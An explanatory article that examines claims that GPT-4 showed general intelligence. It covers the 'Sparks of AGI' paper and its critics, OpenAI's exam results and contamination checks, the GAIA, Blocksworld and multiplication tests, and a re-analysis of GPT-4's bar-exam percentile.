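# Was GPT-4 highly intelligent? What performance on separate tasks shows about general intelligence

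## What was claimed about GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. A large language model is a neural network (a program governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers) trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. The same month, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, argued that GPT-4 was an early form of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a disputed label for AI with broad ability at or above some human level. Other researchers thought the claim was empty or untestable. The dispute has continued after GPT-4 because it also concerns other models, and what success on many separate tasks shows about intelligence.

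### Language models and benchmarks

During training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the right word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the trained model picks a next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

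*GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes OpenAI's description of the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents from the internet and from licensed sources. It then tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. The company withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it had assembled the training text, citing competition and safety.

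Researchers usually compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several thousand multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or short programming problems that are checked automatically. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) observes that the field takes results across a set of benchmarks as evidence for or against "general" intelligence.

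GPT-4-era systems are the leading language models released from GPT-4 until September 2024, when the first widely released reasoning models came out. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The GPT-4-era group includes GPT-4, its variant GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5. As of October 2026, later systems are far better than all of these at mathematics, programming and long tasks that require tools, and some tests that GPT-4 failed are now too easy to separate the best models. Scores from 2023 and 2024 are therefore evidence only about the models of those years.

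### The "Sparks" paper

Microsoft's researchers had access to GPT-4 before the public did. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they worked with it for six months while connecting it to the search engine Bing, and they used a version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned for release.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues placed an early version of GPT-4 in a new group of models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that show "more general intelligence than previous AI models". They reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in fields from mathematics and coding to medicine, law and psychology, with no special prompting, and that its performance in all of them was "strikingly close to human-level". Given this breadth and depth, they believed GPT-4 "could reasonably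 be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

The team qualified its claim with more than the words "early" and "incomplete". In passages that The Decoder quoted, the team denied that GPT-4 was perfect at what it did, that it came close to doing everything a human can do, or that it had motives and goals of its own. The team also called the model's patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like". Many readers will have missed these qualifications, because the team had set aside the usual meaning of AGI. In a May 2023 New York Times article on the paper, which Khaleej Times reprinted, Cade Metz explained AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do.

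Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, made stronger claims in a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and said he had never expected to live to see a real artificial intelligence. He also explained why his team had put the standard benchmarks aside.

Part of the reason was contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. Google had released a large collection of tests called BIG-bench with an identifying code hidden in it, so that researchers could tell whether a model had been trained on it. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had been trained on all of BIG-bench. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the code shows only that some text containing it was in the training data, but the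 doubt was enough to make any BIG-bench score unreliable. He also found the existing tests too easy for GPT-4 and badly suited to open-ended work. A favourable film review, for example, has no single right answer, and one that differs from the human example may be better.

Tests designed for people had a different defect. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the website that offered them. Bubeck thought the obvious headline, that Amazon could hire GPT-4, was misleading. GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next, and the interviews didn't test for this kind of memory because every human candidate has it.

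So the team wrote its own questions, looking for ones nobody would have answered online. The best known came from Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter liked unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from typed commands, and got a rough but recognisable animal with a horn and a tail. He was fairly sure that no TikZ unicorn existed on the internet, and he took the drawing as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn and was not copying one. Metz described a follow-up in which the researchers deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. This result is more informative than the drawing because GPT-4 had to work out what the remaining code depicted and what was missing, which is harder to explain as recall of a stored picture.

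The researchers also asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It proposed setting the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and laying the laptop on top of them, to make a flat platform for the next layer. The answer startled the researchers, who had meant the puzzle to require an intuitive grasp of the physical world. It is weaker evidence of such a grasp if similar puzzles were in the training text, and outsiders could not find out whether they were. The same doubt applies to a third example, a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because the proof itself is in many textbooks and only the verse was new.

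### The definition of intelligence behind it

The team took its standard for testing GPT-4 from psychology. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. Gottfredson added that intelligence is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts".

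Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, drafted this statement for the Wall Street Journal during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and its place in American society. She invited 131 academics to sign it. Of the 100 who replied in time, 52 agreed and 48 declined. Seven of those who declined thought the statement did not represent the mainstream of the field, and four disputed its conception of intelligence. The definition therefore had respectable support but not a consensus. Much of the rest of the statement concerned racial differences in IQ, including the suggestion that they might be partly genetic, a view that mainstream science now regards as discredited. Bubeck and colleagues' use of the definition does not depend on those passages.

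GPT-4's testers acknowledged that it did not satisfy the whole definition. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* notes that the exception they named was planning. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport retold two examples from a talk that Bubeck gave at MIT. The team showed GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The solution is to change the 4 to a 6, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. When asked for a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first, GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

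Bubeck traced such failures to the way the model writes. It commits to one word after another and cannot try out a choice before making it. Once it has made a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text from which it predicts, and it carries on by justifying the error. He and his colleagues raised the possibility that further progress would need something beyond next-word prediction. (He was less sure that prediction was a limit on training than that it was a limit on writing.)

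The other gap was that GPT-4 did not learn from use. A user who taught it an unfamiliar programming interface one day had to explain it again the next. For this reason, Bubeck accepted the description "lowercase" AGI in the podcast, and said he thought the system would deserve capital letters if it had memory and could learn.

At MIT he said that if people care about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new things, they "have to call GPT-4 intelligent". His list leaves out planning and both kinds of learning, which are on the 1994 list. Judged against the full list, his evidence supports the more modest conclusion that GPT-4 had several of the abilities that make up intelligence and lacked others.

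### The first objections

Gary Marcus replied within a day or so of the announcement. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and the claim silly, because it was so open to interpretation that a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His more serious complaint was that the training data was secret. Without knowing what the model was trained on, nobody can tell whether it can handle unfamiliar cases, which is the question that matters most about a model of this kind. Marcus also cited the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, a test question could stop being new soon after a researcher typed it in.

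Outsiders also had no access to the version that was tested. Metz noted that outside experts could not verify the results because the Microsoft team had used a GPT-4 without the later tuning against hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Anyone who repeated the prompts on the public version was therefore testing a different system, and their results could neither confirm nor refute the reported ones.

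Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Metz that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the team itself had called its approach subjective and informal. This seems to be the strongest objection to the unicorn and egg examples. The team wrote the prompts, chose which results to present and judged how good they were, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The examples still show that GPT-4 could do these things at least once, but not how often it would succeed on similar requests that someone else had picked. Ece Kamar, one of the team, conceded to Metz that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

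Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, told Wired that the paper reported interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims" (Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Ringer objected that calling such systems highly intelligent encourages people to trust them even where they are deeply flawed.

Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, told Metz that they had not known how to describe the system's behaviour, and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought the phrase would capture the imagination of other researchers. On that account, the title was an invitation to study and discuss the model, not a measurement. Alex Petrov, in *Clippers 10/3*, a notice for a talk on intelligence in language models, wrote that many machine-learning researchers thought the paper a disgrace to their profession, while he and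 others found it insightful and of pivotal importance. He attributed the split to scientists not knowing how to evaluate opaque models of this size.

### Strong, general and intelligent

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "highly intelligent", which conflates three claims. A system is strong if it scores high on given tasks. It is general if it does well across a wide range of tasks. It is intelligent if it has some property that explains its scores and should also help it succeed on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

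A pocket calculator beats every human at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic. Nobody calls it intelligent, because a fixed procedure that engineers built into its circuits fully explains its results. It is also not an early AGI, because it lacks the breadth that the Microsoft team stressed, and this at least partly answers Marcus's jibe.

Most people would call a ten-year-old child both general and intelligent, even though her scores on professional tests would be close to zero. She would fail a bar exam, which GPT-4 passed, and could not write most of the programs it wrote. But she can learn a card game from one explanation and still know it next week, plan a birthday party, notice that a friend is upset, and find another way home when the road is closed. The 1994 definition fits her well, including the parts about planning and learning that GPT-4 had trouble with.

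Breadth can also occur without intelligence. Bubeck's own example was the search engine, which returns good answers to hard questions on almost any subject but which, he said, everybody would agree is not intelligent. For him, GPT-4 was different because it could explain and discuss its answers. That is a reasonable thing to look for, but explanation and discussion are also behaviour, and a sceptic can ask what produces them, as she can with the answers.

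Bubeck hypothesized that training produced intelligence in GPT-4 because the training text was so large and varied that only intelligence could unify it. In support, he described an experiment with two small networks. One was trained only on systems of linear equations, and the other on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, the size it had trained on, but failed at four or five. The second could solve the larger systems too. He thought the variety of its training text had forced it to find more general principles. He gave no figures, and a result about school algebra in small networks is weak evidence about GPT-4. He said it might take decades to find out whether the hypothesis was correct.

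The early objections weaken some of these claims more than others. Hand-picked prompts are weak evidence of generality, because they sample the tasks that the testers thought of and liked. Secret training data most weaken the claim of intelligence, because a high exam score could come from memorised answers. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued in 2019, four years before GPT-4, that benchmarks measure skill. As *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* summarises his argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

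## Which tasks did GPT-4 do as well as people?

The Microsoft team wrote its own questions for GPT-4 and judged the answers itself. OpenAI tested the model more systematically, with exams that people sit for university admission, college credit and professional licences. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model in March 2023, gives 34 exam and contest scores and seven benchmark scores. GPT-4 did as well as a good human candidate on most of the exams and scored near the bottom on a few. Later in 2023, other researchers found simple-looking tasks that most people could do but GPT-4 mostly could not.

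### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took its questions from official past papers and practice papers in study books it had bought. Collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre gave GPT-4 the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise.

For a multiple-choice section, the prompt began with questions from a similar exam and sample answers to them. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each new question, and OpenAI took the answer letter from that explanation. For nearly all of these exams, OpenAI had two test papers. It adjusted its method on one and ran GPT-4 on the other once for the final score, so it could not keep changing the prompt until the reported score looked good.

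GPT-4 wrote each essay once, from a simple instruction, and one or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked it. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, following the official guidelines. When a written question included a diagram, OpenAI described it in words. This may have made some questions a little easier, since human candidates have to read the diagram themselves.

To get a percentile, OpenAI combined the section scores using the best public approximation of each exam's formula, then looked up the total in the latest available distribution of human scores. GPT-4 scored at about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, meaning it did at least as well as about 88% of test takers. OpenAI gave percentile ranges for the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, because they have only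 five grades. About 15% of biology candidates get the top grade of 5, so a 5 could fall anywhere from the 85th to the 100th percentile. Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), moved GPT-4's bar exam result from about the 90th percentile to the 68th among people who sat the exam in July.

### The check for contamination

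OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training text for the exam questions. It removed the spaces and symbols from each question, chose three strings of 50 characters at random, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training text. It then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two results.

In the training data, the search found none of the bar exam questions, 39% of the LSAT questions and 73% of those in AP US History. GPT-4 did not consistently score higher where there was more overlap. On the LSAT, it got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorised the answers. The AP English Language and AP English Literature exams were 79% and 92% contaminated, and it got only a 2 out of 5 on each. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect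 on the overall results.

That conclusion seems reasonable for exact copies, but OpenAI listed several limitations of the check. It would miss a question with slightly different wording, so GPT-4 could have seen many close variants of a standard biology question without the check detecting them. The search also mostly ignored answers, so a question could count as contaminated even if its answer was nowhere in the training text. This may partly explain the LSAT result.

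OpenAI left the BIG-bench collection out of its results because parts of it had accidentally got into GPT-4's training text. This partly confirms Bubeck's suspicion. OpenAI also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but not on the test problems. It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between a score on unfamiliar material and a score after training for that particular test.

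### The highest and lowest scores

The table gives results from both ends of OpenAI's list. MMLU is a set of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The AMC 10 is a maths contest for students up to tenth grade (about age 16). Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives contestants a chess-style rating.

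| Test | GPT-4 in March 2023 | Compared with people | Standing by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 out of 170 | about 99th percentile | Laboratories rarely report it |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | about 90th percentile (disputed) | Laboratories rarely report it |
| LSAT | 163 out of 180 | about 88th percentile | Laboratories rarely report it |
| AP Biology | 5 out of 5 | 85th to 100th percentile | Laboratories rarely report it |
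| GSM8K | 92.0% | no human score in OpenAI's report | Saturated |
| MMLU | 86.4% | estimate for experts: 89.8% | Saturated |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | no human score in OpenAI's report | Saturated |
| AP English Language | 2 out of 5 | 14th to 44th percentile | Laboratories rarely report it |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd percentile | Laboratories rarely report it |
| AMC 10 | 30 out of 150 | about 6th to 12th percentile | Reasoning models solve much harder contest problems |
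| Codeforces | rating of 392 | below 5th percentile | Reasoning models compete with strong human contestants |

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) already described MMLU and GSM8K as close to solved in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, and attributed this to rapid improvement, possibly combined with contamination. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, newer evaluations were meant to stay hard for years, but models now saturate them within months.

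The MMLU score is perhaps the best single illustration of GPT-4's breadth. Mialon and colleagues note that non-specialists get 34.5% of the questions right. GPT-4 scored far above that and only a little below the estimate for experts. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice exams before it was tuned with human ratings and 74.0% afterward, so it had acquired nearly all of its exam ability by learning to predict text.

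The low scores have different explanations. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got 5 of the 25 questions right, the average result of guessing at random among five options. On Codeforces, it could solve some contest problems, but very unreliably. Its rating came from ten recent contests, with ten attempts allowed at each problem. OpenAI simulated entering each contest repeatedly until the rating settled. In about half of the simulations, GPT-4 solved nothing and ended with a rating of zero, which pulled the average down to 392, though its best single contest gave a rating of around 1,300.

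GPT-4 did badly in English literature mostly because of the essays. It got 73% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 39% of the marks for written answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model it replaced, both got a grade of 2 on each of the two English exams and 4 out of 6 for GRE Writing, around the 54th percentile. Between the two models, OpenAI's figure for the bar exam rose from about the 10th percentile to the 90th. The training that greatly improved answers to legal questions apparently did little for essays, although each English exam had only three written questions, marked by one or two people.

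### Everyday questions

Exams test what few people know or can do without study. Mialon and colleagues, who worked at Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project, instead wanted questions that are easy for people to understand but take several steps to answer. They and a team of paid annotators wrote 466 of them. One question is about the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. An annotator searched the site, found the trial, opened its table and had the answer, 90, after eight minutes. Another question requires identifying the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a photograph on a NASA page, then finding which member of that astronaut's group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was.

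Every question has one short answer that a program can check, and the designers tried to make sure the answer did not appear online in plain text. They sorted the questions into three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and up to about ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps.

Two new annotators answered each question independently, and their success rate of 92% became the human score. That score is slightly too high for people in general, because all the annotators had university degrees and the team counted only questions on which at least one of the two had agreed with the question's author, repairing or dropping the rest. Neither reason is nearly enough to explain the gap with GPT-4, which scored 15%.

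GPT-4 got that score with plugins, which are add-on tools for browsing the web, reading files and running calculations. It scored 30% at Level 1, 10% at Level 2 and 0% at Level 3, while people scored 94%, 92% and 87%. The researchers picked suitable plugins by hand for each question, so 15% is an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen tools. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14% at Level 1 and under 1% at Level 2.

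Without plugins, GPT-4 scored 9%, 3% and 0%. Those scores are weak evidence about its reasoning, because it had no access to the information it needed. When asked where some specimens in a 2010 zoology paper had ended up, it replied that it could not browse the internet. With web access, it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in one search. The scores with plugins are more informative because GPT-4 could look things up. It sometimes changed its search when the results were poor, but it rarely got through a longer series of steps without a mistake, and a single mistake was enough to lose the point.

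Scores on GAIA rose quickly once researchers had reasoning models and better harnesses (the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions during a test). *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported the top score on the test questions in October 2024, 41%, for a system that combined GPT-4o with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In 2025 the best result in the independent runs of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 65%, on the public questions. In those runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56%, and 64% at its high reasoning setting in the same harness, which gives a rough idea of how much reasoning helped. By February 2026 Lenovo's researchers had reported 91% overall and 88% at Level 3 in *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026), about the same as the human scores from 2023. A software vendor has since claimed 93% in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic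 Agent Harness* (2026).

The very high scores belong to systems whose builders were competing for a place on the leaderboard. Generalist agents score lower. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports that the best one on the independent leaderboard scored 74.6% on the 165 public questions. Scores on the public questions also need some caution because the answers are online. For *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company searched its own agent's logs and found that seven scored runs, all with correct answers, contained addresses of pages that hold GAIA material. The company withdrew an earlier claim of 77.6% and did not claim to be better than other systems.

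The weakness that GAIA exposed in GPT-4 has largely gone, at least for agents built with such questions in mind. Some related weaknesses lasted longer. *Gaia2* (2026), a successor test, puts agents in a simulated environment that changes while they work. An average human annotator can solve every task in it. The models did best at searching and carrying out instructions, but only GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet did well at handling ambiguous requests and adapting. Models also struggled with video. In *VideoGAIA* (2026), which asks the same kind of questions about videos, no model reached 60% in August 2026, even though the models could rewatch the clips and search the web. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while the next two versions scored 35% and 37%.

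### Stacking blocks

The Microsoft team had already named planning as a gap in GPT-4's abilities. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) measured planning with Blocksworld, a much older test from AI research. Three to five coloured blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and the task is to list the moves that produce a given stack. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. To reach a block at the bottom of a pile, the planner must first put the others where they won't get in the way of later moves.

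The prompt explained the rules in ordinary English. A program called VAL checked every plan and counted it as correct only if each move was legal and the last one reached the goal. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34%. A more elaborate prompt, which showed it how to track the state of the blocks after each move, raised the number solved only to 214.

The researchers gave 50 people the same rules and example, and one problem each, drawn at random from the 600. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although people hadn't been asked for the shortest plan. The sample is small, but the gap between people and GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 did even worse in a second domain, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, solving 14% of 200 problems.

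Next, the researchers changed the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "on the table" became "planet". The logic of the problems stayed the same, so a conventional planning program would not be affected. GPT-4's successes fell from 206 to 26 with a worked example, and from 210 to 1 without one. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as strong evidence that GPT-4 was matching patterns and not reasoning, since reasoning ought to survive a change of names. The result does show that GPT-4 depended heavily on the familiar words, but the human participants did not get the renamed version, and they would presumably have found it harder too.

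GPT-4 did much better when an outside checker, VAL, pointed out its errors. The researchers gave it this help on 50 of the problems it had failed, for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50, after an average of fewer than four rounds. The same success rate on all its failures would have raised its total to about 88%, above the people's 78%, though nobody told the people what was wrong with their plans. With the renamed actions, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 with the same help. It could usually repair a plan in familiar terms once something else had found the fault, but had more trouble finding the fault itself. The researchers cite their own further work as showing that language models are no better at checking plans than at making them.

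A conventional planner called LPG can also correct GPT-4's faulty plans on its own. When researchers gave it those plans, it turned every one into a valid plan. On the block problems, it needed an average of 8.9 search steps, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. Reasoning models have since become far better at the plain block problems without such help. This improvement fits Bubeck's account of GPT-4's planning failures, since a reasoning model can write out a plan, detect an illegal move and start again before it answers.

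### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication is a useful test because its difficulty can increase in small, regular steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. GPT-4 was close to perfect on the smallest problems. It got 59% right when both numbers had three digits, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew longer. ChatGPT got 55% on the three-digit problems. The paper did not test people, but it cited earlier work showing that people can do three-digit multiplication once they have learned the basic rules.

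Anyone who makes occasional slips can be expected to get fewer answers right as the numbers get longer. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and two five-digit numbers take 25. If each product, with its share of the carrying and adding, is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁹ for three-digit numbers and p²⁵ for five-digit numbers. GPT-4's score of 59% on three-digit problems implies that p is about 0.94, which would give a score of a little over 20% on five-digit problems. Its accuracy on the largest problems was well below that, so either it made more slips per step as the problems grew, or it was not going through these steps at all.

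Dziri and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They pointed out that parts of a product can be found without doing the whole multiplication. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 7 × 49 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 is 63. The first digit can often be guessed from the two numbers' first digits. Models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong, which suggests they had learned the shortcuts and not the procedure.

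They also tried to teach the procedure for multiplication to GPT-3, an older model, by training it on about 1.8 million problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it on answers with every step written out had the same result. They did not train GPT-4 this way, so the experiment supports their explanation for GPT-4 only indirectly. The same fall from high accuracy to zero appeared in logic puzzles about who lives in which house and in a problem about choosing numbers from a list, so it was not limited to arithmetic.

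GPT-4's weakness at long multiplication disappears when it can use a tool. The researchers give a short Python function that multiplies numbers of any length, and by late 2023 GPT-4 could write and run such code in ChatGPT's data analysis mode. Whether a model can do long multiplication unaided still has some theoretical interest, but scores from early 2023 are a poor guide to how well reasoning models would do it.

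### Difficulty for people and difficulty for GPT-4

A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly plan how to restack four blocks. GPT-4 passed the exam but could not reliably plan the restacking. It also scored in the top 1% on the semifinal of a national biology olympiad for high-school students, yet it could not reliably look up facts that took an annotator a few minutes to find. Researchers call this kind of profile jagged because success at one task is a poor guide to success at others that look similar or easier to people.

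Within a single kind of task, however, GPT-4 mostly did worse on the problems that people find harder. On the programming site LeetCode, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its scores on the theory papers for three ranks of sommelier fell from 92% to 86% to 77% as the rank rose. It also did worse at each higher level of GAIA and with each increase in the size of the numbers it had to multiply. Its order of difficulty differed from people's mainly across kinds of task, for example between answering legal questions and making plans.

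One apparent exception is probably noise. GPT-4 scored 60 points on the AMC 12, the contest for older students, but only 30 on the AMC 10. That is a difference of five questions on papers of 25 questions each, and the version of GPT-4 without the later tuning did better on the AMC 10 (28%) than on the AMC 12 (20%).

When GPT-4 was released, Marcus called its exam results astonishing but complained that there was no way to anticipate which problems it would work on. This was slightly too strong, because before training had finished, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on groups of HumanEval problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Most of the predictions were accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Such forecasts require scores from smaller models on the same kind of problem, so Marcus was right about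 kinds of tasks that nobody has tried.

The evidence from 2023 therefore shows how well GPT-4 did on particular tasks. An average of those results would not be meaningful, because nobody drew the tasks at random from the things people do. OpenAI used exams, which exist for subjects that are easy to set questions on and mark, and whose past papers are often in print. Valmeekam's, Dziri's and Mialon's teams were looking for things GPT-4 could not do. A different choice of tests could have made the same model look much stronger or weaker.

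## When is a comparison with human scores fair?

OpenAI gave a percentile for most of GPT-4's exam scores, and each percentile compares the model with a particular group of people. The phrase "human-level" doesn't identify any such group. To judge a claim that a model matches humans, a reader needs to know who took the test, how much time and practice they had, what they could look up, and whether they had any reason to try hard.

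The choice of people often matters most, because an average adult, a trained professional and the best performer in a field can be very far apart. GPT-4's MMLU score fell between those of non-specialists and experts, so it could be described as either better or worse than people's. IBM avoided this ambiguity in chess by playing its program Deep Blue against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues contrast that match with language research in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). They write that the human baseline in language research (the score of a specified group of people on the same test) is often a vague estimate that systems simply have to beat.

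### The bar exam

The press and legal scholars widely repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that percentile. OpenAI's technical report lists sources for other exams' percentiles but not for this one, and the exam's publisher, the National Conference of Bar Examiners, doesn't release percentiles.

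He found the most likely explanation in a footnote. Katz and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the exam, wrote in an early draft of their paper that it would approach the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts for its own exam, which was very similar. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 out of 400 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298.

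February is a bad month for comparing GPT-4's bar exam score with human scores, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were retaking the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the state's charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

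Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. Nobody publishes their scores in full, so he assumed they follow a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essay half to match, which makes the average total 287.6. He worked out the spread of the totals from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On the resulting curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4.

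The position among people who passed follows from those two numbers. Out of every 100 first-timers, 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, including all 31 who fail, so it beats 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his own table lists that figure for a score of 300, so the 45th fits GPT-4's score better.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
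|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. GPT-4 did somewhat better than the average first-time candidate, somewhat worse than the typical new lawyer, and far worse than the top 1% of first-timers, who score about 370. An adult who had never studied law would almost certainly have done much worse than GPT-4, but such adults don't sit the exam, so they aren't in any of these percentiles.

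The essay figures are the least certain. To get the 15th percentile, Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. He concedes that this is implausible, since strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Some people with low essay scores therefore passed, so GPT-4's true position among those who passed is probably a little higher than the 15th percentile.

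The essay score, 140 out of 200, may also be wrong. Official graders are trained, use a detailed marking guide, and check that they agree by first marking 30 trial essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and colleagues were lawyers but reported no such training or guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with "good" answers published by Maryland, but the actual scores of those answers are unknown. They did have independent lawyers mark blinded samples, and those lawyers gave marks at least as high as theirs. Small errors matter because many candidates have scores near the middle. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers on the essay half of the exam.

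The multiple-choice score is better supported. When Martínez ran that half of the exam 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right on average, almost exactly the original result. He then varied the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and settings used to get a model's best performance. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he used the best prompt from his earlier runs and added sample questions with worked answers. Among people who had passed the exam, those scores would rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half. Human candidates usually spend weeks on practice questions, so giving the model a few samples seems fair.

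Other conditions are harder to equalise. The exam gives people twelve hours in total, and GPT-4 finished in six minutes, according to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. The exam is also closed-book, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took it open-book because its parameters encode so much of its training text. That argument is a little unfair, since GPT-4 had nothing to consult during the exam and human candidates memorise law too, although GPT-4 was trained on far more text than they had read. Candidates also need only to pass and gain almost nothing from a higher score, so a high percentile means less here than on the LSAT, where law schools reward every extra point.

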